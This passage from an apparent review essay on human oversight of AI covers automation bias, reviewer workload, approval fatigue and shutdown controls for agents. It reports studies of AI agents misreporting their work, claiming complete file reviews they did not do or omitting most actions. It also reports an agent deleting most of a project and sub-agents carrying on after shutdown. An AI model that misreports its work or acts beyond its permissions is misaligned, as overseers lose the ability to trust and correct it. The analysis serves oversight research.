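All seven combinations beat the clinicians alone. Only three also beat the AI, and in those three the clinicians alone were already at least slightly better than the AI. The largest gain, in the X-ray study, is the least certain because it comes from seven orthopaedists reading 12 images, and they sometimes changed an answer that the AI had agreed with.

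According to Campagner and colleagues' counts, clinicians in the other four studies kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements with the AI, and were wrong more often than right when they did. Campagner and colleagues call the pattern in these studies a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but the counts suggest that clinicians were not discouraged. A hospital that urged its clinicians to be more sceptical of the AI would probably make the results worse.

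### What the pooled experiments found

Seven studies are a small sample. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, is the standard reference. It pools 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. An effect size here is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, a unit that lets researchers compare very different tasks.

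On average, combinations of people and AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination beat both by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the AI's results worse by 0.54 where the AI was better.

One research team found both patterns using the same set-up. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, a hypothesis that fits the clinical studies well.

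The kind of task mattered too. Combinations lost 0.27 on tasks where participants chose from a fixed set of options and gained 0.19 on tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain could be due to chance, since it is based on only 34 effect sizes. Accepting or overriding an output is a choice between fixed options, so the better results for creative work give little reason to expect that review will help. Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference on average.

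These averages can't reliably predict what will happen in a particular hospital, because results varied enormously between experiments. Many of the experiments also measured overall accuracy, which treats all errors alike. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that including people may be worthwhile even if they lower average accuracy, provided they prevent rare and very serious errors. The choice of measure can even reverse the conclusion within a single study. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists working with an AI to score disturbances in sleep recordings typically did no better than the AI alone at identifying single events, but when they used it to check their work, they often did better than it on the total counts that matter clinically.

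*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023, which gave some reason to think the problem might fade. But in *AutoAnalysis*, a successor covering only generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found the old pattern again in an almost entirely new set of 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two by 0.35. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the task.

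The same three researchers conducted this replication, and AI agents did the searching and data extraction with only small human checks. The comparison with the better of the two rests on only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes. Excluding the outlying experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20 but does not eliminate it, so the newer evidence does not support the idea that better AI eliminates the problem.

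The most interesting criticism is that participants had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined all 74 papers in the original meta-analysis. Participants typically worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice and without finding out which answers were right. Only 10 papers included conditions with such feedback. The combination of human and AI did slightly better than the better of the two alone when participants got feedback (by 0.12) and slightly worse when they didn't (by 0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. Explanations were associated with a clear loss of 0.31 without feedback and an uncertain gain of 0.30 with it.

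None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else may explain the difference. The idea is still plausible, because nobody can learn when to distrust a system without finding out when it was wrong. Some overseers never get that information. A hospital can find out whether a patient was bleeding, but a court has no way to know whether a defendant it detained would have committed a crime if released.

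### Reviewing some cases instead of all of them

The break-even condition suggests giving reviewers the cases where errors are common. Suppose that in the example with 10,000 decisions, half of the 200 errors are among the 1,000 decisions about which the system is least confident. A reviewer who sees only these 1,000, and performs as before, catches 60 errors and wrongly reverses 27 correct decisions. The total number of errors falls from 200 to 167, whereas reviewing every decision raised it to 374. The drawback is that nobody reviews the other 100 errors, where the system was more confident, and the most serious error could be among them.

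An experiment with 227 professional radiologists supports dividing up the cases. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had them read chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. They helped when the AI was very confident and did harm when it was uncertain. (Accuracy here means agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists, since most of the conditions have no definitive test.)

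Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. On these results, an uncertain case should go to a person, perhaps without the AI's prediction. The researchers expect shared decisions to become much more useful if radiologists learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own information correctly.

### Why a second reviewer may add little

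Another common remedy is to add a second reviewer. If each reviewer misses 40% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of errors. If both rely on a display that hides the evidence, they miss the same errors, and the share missed by both can be as high as 40%. In general, if each reviewer misses a share *m* of errors and the correlation between their misses is *r*, both miss a share of *m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*). With a 40% miss rate, a correlation of 0.5 gives 28%.

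Reviewers who work separately don't necessarily miss errors independently, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. Suppose half of the errors are obvious and each of two reviewers misses 10% of them, while the other half are subtle and each misses 70%. Each reviewer misses 40% of errors overall. If their misses were independent, 16% of errors would get past both, but in this case 25% do.

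A second reviewer can also add false overrides, so the organisation has to decide who can reverse a decision. In the original example, one reviewer leaves 374 wrong final decisions. If there are two fully independent reviewers and either can reverse a decision alone, they catch 168 of the 200 errors but wrongly reverse about 579 correct decisions, and the total rises to 611. If both must agree, they catch only 72 errors but make about 9 false overrides, and the total falls to 137. Letting either reviewer reverse a decision is better than requiring agreement only if a missed error does more than about 5.9 times as much harm as a false override. If the two reviewers always make the same judgments, the total is 374 under both rules.

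The AI Act requires two people to separately confirm a biometric match, so either can reject it. This makes sense where a wrongful arrest is much worse than a lost lead. But if both people compare the same two photographs, they may well both mistake a close resemblance for a match.

The same problem can arise between a reviewer and the system. The radiologists in the experiment gave the AI's predictions too little weight, but they also treated those predictions as independent of their own readings, even though both came from the same X-ray. If a shadow on the image misleads both the AI and the radiologist, their agreement looks like confirmation but counts the same evidence twice. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports that a slightly less accurate AI can produce better joint results if it learned from information the person doesn't already see.

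A second reviewer may therefore help more by having different evidence than by having more skill. Clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses, so a hospital could have one doctor read the scan without the tool's highlights while another examines the patient.

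## Giving the overseer time, a bearable workload and the power to stop

Whether a human can oversee a system at all depends partly on how quickly harm can happen. A bleed usually takes a while to kill, so a hospital can take the time to get better evidence by having one doctor read the scan while another examines the patient. A person supervising a moving car doesn't have that much time.

### The time budget of one decision

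For a single decision, the overseer's spare time is

time until harm − (time to notice + time to understand + time to act)

where acting includes the time the remedy takes to work. If the result is negative, the overseer cannot prevent the harm, however skilled they are.

Suppose a bank's software wrongly refuses a loan to someone who has to pay for a house in three weeks. The applicant complains after two days, a reviewer reads the file three days later, and the bank reverses the decision two days after that, leaving two weeks before the payment is due.

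Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead, and the car doesn't react. It will reach the pedestrian in 2.9 seconds. Hard braking (at 7 m/s²) takes about 14 metres, which is one second's travel at that speed, so the person supervising the car has 1.9 seconds to notice, understand and hit the brake. At 70 km/h they have less than 0.7 seconds. The supervisor may also brake later than an ordinary driver would, waiting to see whether the car brakes by itself, as it has every other time.

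In the car, it would help to drive more slowly or to fit an automatic emergency brake, the remedy Bainbridge recommended for failures that unfold within seconds. More staff would not help. At the bank, the employer causes any shortage of time. A reviewer who must clear 200 refusals in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, even though every applicant could wait two weeks. An organisation that blames poor review on a lack of time should check whether the harm really comes that fast or whether it has hired too few reviewers.

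The bank can also delay the harm by holding every refusal for a day before sending it, which gives a reviewer time to correct mistakes before the applicant has to complain.

### The authority to stop

Spare time is of little use to an overseer who is penalised for using it. Suppose that stopping a production line costs €5,000 and an accident would cost €200,000. The company should want the overseer to stop the line whenever the chance of an accident is above 2.5%. But if the overseer stops it each time the chance is 5%, about nineteen stops out of twenty will prove unnecessary. An overseer who must justify each of them to an angry manager will learn to wait until they are nearly sure, and by then the time budget may have run out. The manager should judge a stop by what the overseer knew at the time, and expect most stops to look unnecessary afterwards.

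The overseer also needs a stop that works, which is hard to ensure with AI agents. These are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as files, programs and websites. One agent can start others and hand them parts of its task. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that if somebody shuts down the first agent, the others may carry on unseen. They recommend that the shutdown signal pass down to every agent in the chain, and that each agent expire after a set time in case the signal doesn't arrive.

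Halting everything can itself cause damage. An agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database may leave some records in the old system and some in the new. Reid and colleagues therefore want reviewers to be able to do more than approve requests or stop an agent. Reviewers should also be able to pause a workflow, withdraw an agent's access to its tools, undo changes that have not yet taken effect, and switch to manual operation.

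### Twenty seconds for each target

The best-known allegation of hurried oversight comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, said the military had checked a sample early in the war, found that about 10% of the people in it were wrongly marked, and went on to use the lists. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, dealt with dozens a day, and mainly checked that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks.

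That check can find an error only if the person wrongly marked is a woman. According to the report, the system also wrongly marked police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name. Most of them would have been men, so spending ten minutes confirming their sex would not have saved them. The officers needed a different question to answer as well as more time.

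Much of the hurry may have been avoidable. Reviewing 37,000 people at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, or five working weeks for one person. At ten minutes each, it would take about 6,200 hours, which 50 analysts could do in a little over three weeks. Someone can be identified as a militant long before any strike, even if the chance to strike then passes quickly. The officers attributed the pace to commanders who kept demanding more targets, which would make this case more like the bank's than the car's.

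The Israeli military rejected the report in a statement published by *The Guardian*. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify or predict who was a militant, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. The officers and the military could both be right about the directives, because a rule requiring independent examination doesn't guarantee that analysts have time for it. Logs of how long each review took would settle much of the dispute, but outsiders have not seen any.

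Governments have argued for more than a decade about how much control people should keep over weapons. In 2023, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Governments had not agreed on one by autumn 2026. A group of government experts has been drafting elements of a possible agreement under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, for a review conference scheduled for November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement, and both Russia and the United States have resisted a new treaty.

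Even a treaty might not cover a system like Lavender. The negotiations concern weapons that select and attack targets without a person stepping in, which excludes a system if an officer approves each name, however briefly. To matter in Gaza, a rule would have had to set a minimum time for the officer's review and specify what they must check.

### How many reviewers a system needs

Overseers of AI agents usually run short of time because they get too many requests. Suppose a company runs 50 agents that each take 20 actions an hour, which makes 1,000 actions. If the company sends 10% of those actions to a person, and each takes two minutes to review, that makes 200 minutes of review every hour, more than three people can do even if they never pause.

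| Share of actions sent to a person | Requests per hour | Minutes of review per hour | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 2,000 | 33.3 |
| 10% | 100 | 200 | 3.3 |
| 3% | 30 | 60 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 20 | 40 | 0.7 |

These are minimums, because nobody reviews for 60 minutes in every hour. If a reviewer can manage 45, the 10% policy needs 4.4 people.

If a company employs only three reviewers, their queue grows by 20 minutes of work every hour, even if they never take a break. After an eight-hour shift, a new request waits about 53 minutes, which counts against the time budget. If the company employs one reviewer and expects them to keep up, they have 36 seconds for each request. The organisation also has to decide what happens to a request that nobody answers. If the agent goes ahead after a while, requests go through because the reviewer is too busy to answer them. If the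 agent waits, work stops, and somebody will soon ask the reviewer to hurry.

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer, which can vary with risk, and tracking how long requests have been waiting and how long reviewers spend on each one. When the load exceeds the maximum, the system must slow down, pause its less important agents, or get more reviewers. Setting these rules in advance spares reviewers from having to argue for relief when they are already busy.

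### What happens when the requests pile up

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny when a person has to approve many requests. It differs from the drop in attention during a long watch where nothing happens. If approval fatigue is severe enough, asking a person to approve more actions can make a system less safe.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who tires as requests accumulate. The reviewer judges the first 25 requests perfectly, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, catching 70% of dangerous actions at the 40th request and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan applied this to 125 agent actions, many of them chosen because they are hard to judge. Sending all of them to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the 64% that scored highest for risk let 42% through, even though nobody reviewed the rest. When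 the reviewer began to tire after 50 requests instead, sending everything let 39% through, while the best policy, which sent 72% of the actions, let 22% through.

An attacker could exploit such a reviewer by burying one malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation, when the system asked about nearly everything, 50 harmless actions were enough for the attack to succeed 40% of the time. When it asked more selectively, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions.

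All of this follows from assuming that the reviewer tires in this way, and Turan presents it as modelling, not as a finding about people. Turan also assumes that the reviewer starts out perfect, which is not true of any real reviewer.

A study of real people found a similar decline from a much lower starting point. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, used to ask the user's permission by default before many of its actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

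If those figures are right, sending people fewer requests would help but not be enough, because even testers who were still fresh approved five out of six dangerous commands.

An automatic check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. As a second line of defence, the testers would have added almost nothing, because they caught only 6 commands that the check missed. Together, the two would have stopped 89.6% of the commands and let 110 through.

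This comparison calls for some caution because Anthropic was explaining why it had replaced most permission requests with the automatic check. The testers had no files of their own at stake, and people may take more care with their own computers. The comparison also covers only misses, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The article doesn't give the share of harmless commands that the check or the testers refused in the experiment. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

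Its figures from ordinary use are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of permission requests, but most requests are probably harmless. By contrast, they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes for tasks, so they evidently read the plans. But they may reject a plan because they want something different, which doesn't show that they would spot a danger.

### Turning the requests off

People who tire of approving requests can turn them off. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of AI agents misusing access to files, from February 2024 to March 2026. They counted 158 as confirmed harm, while the others described a demonstrated attack or a weakness that had not yet hurt anyone.

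The way users reviewed requests contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of those 80, the request did not give the user enough information to judge it. One user switched off protection against deletion so that an agent could tidy up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Public reports can't show how often such failures happen, because people rarely post about an agent that deleted the right files. They also can't show that asking would have prevented the 80 cases, since a user who had kept the requests on might have approved the harmful one too.

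Anthropic's earlier study of its users, as reported in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that experienced users let the agent proceed without asking more often than new users did, but also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving actions ("in the loop") to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed ("on the loop"). That may be a sensible way to use limited attention, but an interruption rate doesn't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

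### When AI writes the code and people review it

Software companies have relied on human review for decades. A programmer proposes a change, known as a pull request, and a colleague checks it before it becomes part of the product. AI agents can now write these changes much faster than people can read them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year, measured by accepted pull requests per engineer. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time AI was writing about 90% of pull requests. The company roughly reached its target after ten months, while the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received an automated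 review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also increasingly approved changes without comment.

The target may have made this worse. A reviewer who delays a colleague's change also sets back the figure the company uses to measure success, so the company was discouraging delays even though it didn't forbid them.

But the company did not have to reverse or repair a larger share of its changes than before. Much of the old review may have been unnecessary, or the lighter review may have let through faults, such as security holes, that stayed hidden for longer than the study lasted. He and colleagues studied a single company that was unusually keen on AI, and they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

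Public projects show a similar pattern, and the evidence is similarly uncertain. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular projects, though people may have read them without leaving a record. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in projects by AI developers, the share of changes without traceable AI use that people reviewed stayed at about 80% throughout the study period, but people reviewed under 30% of changes from a heavily automated group it calls "fleet operators". That group's review rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so automation can explain at most part of the gap.

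These studies record whether anyone reviewed a change. To see how individual reviewers changed with experience, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews. Across 11,429 reviews of agent-written code by 400 people, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of people's reviews. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general.

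The obvious alternative explanation is that the agents got better. Yu and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule this out, although they found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did. That is weak evidence against the alternative, because each reviewer gains experience as time passes. The drop in comments doesn't settle the question either, since even a careful reviewer would comment less on better code. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a later analysis of the same question, found that reviewers' behaviour had changed but found no deterioration in the language of their reviews.

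*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of developers, does not support the idea that AI reviewers eliminate the problem of human reviewers having too much to read. Its interviews suggest that teams turn to AI review because they already have this problem. Developers then also have to check the AI's comments, and 89% of them check whether those comments are valid.

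### Asking often or asking only about what cannot be undone

An organisation that cannot review every action has to choose which ones to ask the overseer about. The evidence above suggests that an overseer who is asked often soon stops looking or turns the requests off, even though the appeal of asking often is that a person sees each action before it happens.

If the overseer is asked only about risky actions, somebody has to define "risky". Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes and label the same 125 actions. The cautious reviewer labelled 45 of them safe and the pragmatic one 87. Human reviewers might agree more, though they also differ in how much risk they accept. Whether an action can be undone is a more factual question, and the answer directly affects how long the overseer has to respond. The overseer has a month to notice a missing file if the organisation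 can restore it for that long, but has to catch a message giving a password to a stranger before the agent sends it.

The designer also partly controls the category. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them, and saves a snapshot after each command. The agent can work without asking, because deleting a file in that layer leaves the original untouched. The system interrupts the user only when the agent tries to reach something sensitive, such as a private key, because reading a secret can't be undone. In 11 test tasks where a command secretly did damage, the agents noticed and undid it in 8. In the other 3, the damage was still in the separate layer, where the user could reject it. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions for the user.

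In the example with 50 agents, suppose this reduces the requests from 10% of actions to 2%. One reviewer could then spend up to three minutes on each of the 20 requests an hour. Software can also filter requests before they reach a person. Cursor, which sells another coding agent, reports that only about 7% of chats interrupt the user when an automatic check screens the agent's actions. A low interruption rate is good only if the check rarely lets dangerous actions through, and the 7% figure doesn't measure how often it does.

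The drawback of asking less is that a reversible mistake still does harm if nobody notices it. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell, about one user in ten discovered the damage only later, and 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent. A deleted photograph is recoverable until the backup expires, and a wrong figure in a spreadsheet is easy to correct until somebody pays an invoice based on it.

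Somebody therefore still has to review the changes at the end, and this can again leave people with too much to review. If the 50 agents leave 980 unreviewed actions an hour and reviewers check them one by one at two minutes each, the company needs almost as many reviewers as if the agents had asked for approval of every action. Reviewing at the end saves time only if the reviewer sees the combined result, so that a file an agent rewrote ten times appears once, in its final state. Even then, a reviewer who faces a list of 300 changed files at the end of the workday may accept them all with one click.

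## What the overseer must be shown

A list of 300 changed files shows a reviewer which files the agent touched, but not what the changes do, whether they were part of the task, or what the organisation would lose if one of them were wrong. Even with plenty of time, the reviewer would have to look elsewhere for that information.

An informed overseer needs five things. For the radiologist with the haemorrhage detector, they might be:

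- the evidence behind the case, meaning the scan itself as well as the score
- the system's known failure types, such as a tendency to miss thin bleeds close to the bone
- its current reliability, meaning how often it has been right this month in this hospital
- the effect of approving, which is that the patient goes home tonight and nobody looks at the scan again
- at least one source that does not come from the system, such as an examination of the patient

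Knowing how a system fails helps the overseer decide where to look. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people who knew the subject 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about working out where the AI was weak and looking for undeserved points there, and they asked for an interface that would help them do so. These were design workshops, so they show what overseers want, but overseers might catch no more errors with such an interface.

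Of everything overseers must be shown, a system's current reliability is the hardest for them to work out themselves. Hundreds of American hospitals were using a sepsis-warning model before anyone had evaluated it independently. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) reports that when researchers later tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Individual clinicians were poorly placed to notice this because they see one alert at a time.

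Even showing the overseer a run of cases with known outcomes may not be enough. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had 118 physicians decide whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug. The drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians saw each result immediately, yet on a scale from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 0 for both groups, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 68 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47 for the others.

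The physicians' error came partly from how they gathered evidence. They gave the drug to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients, so on average they saw only six or seven of those 30 patients go without it. They had no other evidence, and Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to a system they believed had been validated may have been sensible. But a small table with four recovery rates, all of them 70%, would have made the error obvious. An organisation should calculate these rates for its overseers.

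### Why the system's own summary is not a check

The system's own account of its work is the easiest thing to show an overseer, but it is a poor check because the same process produces both. If a detector mistakes a bleed for a shadow on a scan, its summary will report a shadow.

With AI agents, the account can also be wrong about what the agent did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had agents review sets of files containing planted defects. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file entirely unread. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the reports on these incomplete runs were misleading, because they either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. If a model at the low end of that range leaves files unread at the average rate, then out of 100 runs, 32 are complete and about 40 are incomplete with no sign of it in the report.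 A report from that model that mentions no gap is therefore more likely than not to come from an incomplete run.

These were test scenarios, and ordinary work may go better, but users complain of the same thing. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) collected user reports of failures, and in 679 of them (10.3%) an agent had misstated what it did. One user asked for changes to 15 files and later found that the agent had not updated one of them, despite reporting that it had.

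An accurate summary can also leave out almost everything the agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that agents' reports mentioned about one action in eleven. The reports also drifted toward the agent's original plan, and drifted further when the agent had departed further from it. This makes checking a report against the plan a less reliable way to notice that the agent strayed. Some overseers skip even that comparison. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do.

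A summary is still useful as an index to the evidence. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that a report list the agent's actions and also state what they establish. One agent ran a linter, a program that looks for mistakes in code, and cut the output down to a line showing that the linter had checked 236 files in 144 milliseconds. That line doesn't show whether the linter found anything. An overseer needs the full output, and should get it directly from the linter.

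### How strongly a wrong suggestion pulls

An overseer who has evidence that the system is wrong may still follow it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured this automation bias in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps decide what care the patient gets next. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a category supposedly suggested by an AI. The suggestion was right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the readers a reason to trust the AI, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

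| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All of these readers could see the mammogram. Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong.

The drop overstates the harm from wrong suggestions. Every reading came with a suggestion, so nobody knows what the same radiologists would have scored alone. Right suggestions may have raised the first figure while wrong ones lowered the second. Sánchez adds that the error rate was far higher than in systems in clinical use and that no patient depended on the answers.

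A smaller experiment in the same review does include unaided reading. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, they caught a median of 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The absence of a prompt was enough to mislead them.

Results for experts are mixed. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, the AI marked aneurysms that were not there. Inexperienced readers called 63% of the falsely marked scans unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both times. But the study had only nine readers, and a false mark may be easier to dismiss than a wrong category, because the reader can look at the exact spot.

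Awareness of automation bias does not reliably prevent it, so the AI Act's requirement that overseers remain aware of it may not be enough. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound ones. The course may have helped somewhat, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison. In another experiment, wrong advice did about as much harm when physicians believed it came from a human expert. The bias may therefore have less to do with machines than with how people take advice when they are unsure.

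### When a good system goes bad

Schlicker and colleagues studied a system that worked well and then broke down, which worries hospitals more than the scattered errors that Dratsch and colleagues added to an otherwise steady system. Their 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. The AI was then right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third and 0% of the fourth. In the last ten, the picture of the heartbeat also came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong.

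With the AI's help, participants got 81.5% right in the first block, less than the AI alone. In the second and third blocks they did better than the AI, but worse than they had done before seeing its advice. In the fourth block, where the AI was always wrong, they got 58.3% right, so they ended up with its wrong answer in more than 40% of cases. Their unaided judgments did not get significantly worse over the four blocks, so harder recordings do not explain the decline.

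Afterwards, only six participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 (37.5%) said so. Anyone who fully understood the last block could have scored 100% by giving the opposite of every suggestion.

Participants' trust in the AI fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, but their confidence in their own first judgments fell sooner, even though those judgments were as good as before. The researchers tentatively suggest that people who had heard the 96% figure blamed themselves for the disagreements. If so, showing an outdated reliability figure does more harm than showing none.

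The study has clear limits, most of which the paper reports. Of the 48 participants, 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced physicians, though experience made no difference to the results. They worked in a quiet room with headphones, without a patient to examine or other clinical information. The blocks always came in the same order, and the decline was much faster than a real one might be. The study cannot separate the effect of the AI's failure in the last block from that of the mismatched picture. In a real clinic, people would have more time to notice a slower decline, but it would be subtler and they would be busier.

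### Explanations

Explanations have often made people accept right and wrong advice alike, according to the summary of earlier experiments in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026). Researchers have hoped for years that seeing the reasons for bad advice would help overseers catch it. In one of the exceptions, showing people which inputs had mattered most led them to adopt more of the right advice without accepting more of the wrong.

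Their own experiment had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. When the advice came with explanations, people followed right advice in 74.6% of cases, up from 69.9%, and rejected wrong advice in 37.7%, down from 40.0%, though the second difference could be chance. Accuracy rose by about three points because people followed the AI more often and it was usually right. Participants were no better at spotting its mistakes, and even the most accurate group, at 66.9%, did worse than the AI alone.

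Some participants also saw two separate AI verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not these verdicts agreed. People still treated agreement as confirmation, and they ignored disagreement. Overall, the extra verdicts made them follow right advice 4.9 percentage points more often and reject wrong advice 6.1 points less often. If those effects held for other systems, the display would improve accuracy only where the AI was right more than about 55% of the time. It would do harm when the system was failing, which is when an overseer needs it to help.

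Professional knowledge only partly protects overseers from wrong AI suggestions. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and laypeople answered questions about tutoring. Wrong suggestions made both groups err more often, whether the AI gave only a label, added written reasoning, or highlighted passages. When it gave only a wrong label, tutors answered incorrectly 66% of the time and laypeople 75.5%.

A better option is to show the overseer the evidence without the argument. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people to check the factual accuracy of sentences written by an AI. A second AI searched the web and assembled quotations, reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score, and different groups saw different parts of this. On the 280 sentences where the second AI was least certain, people got 69.3% right unaided and 73.3% with only the search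 results and quotations. This evidence improved their accuracy when the second AI's verdict, which they didn't see, was right, and didn't reduce it when the verdict was wrong. People who also saw the reasoning and verdict did best when the verdict was right, but significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong.

This is the most encouraging result among the remedies, but it has two weaknesses. The AI chose the quotations, and a one-sided selection can mislead even when each quotation is verbatim. The benefit also disappeared in a later round, when the raters had become better at the task. In that round, showing them the full output with the verdict and confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help.

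### Stated uncertainty

In *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggested showing radiologists how confident the system is. The idea is attractive if the confidence is calibrated, meaning the system is right about 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence.

The second AI in the DeepMind study was fairly well calibrated, but raters who saw its verdict with a confidence score still did worse than unaided raters when the verdict was wrong. A score of 60% can suggest doubt, but it also means the AI is more likely right than wrong. To use the score well, raters had to know that they were right about 69% of the time themselves, and few people know their own accuracy.

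Showing alternatives has a similar weakness. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two best answers to questions where the model had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the second estimate is uncertain.

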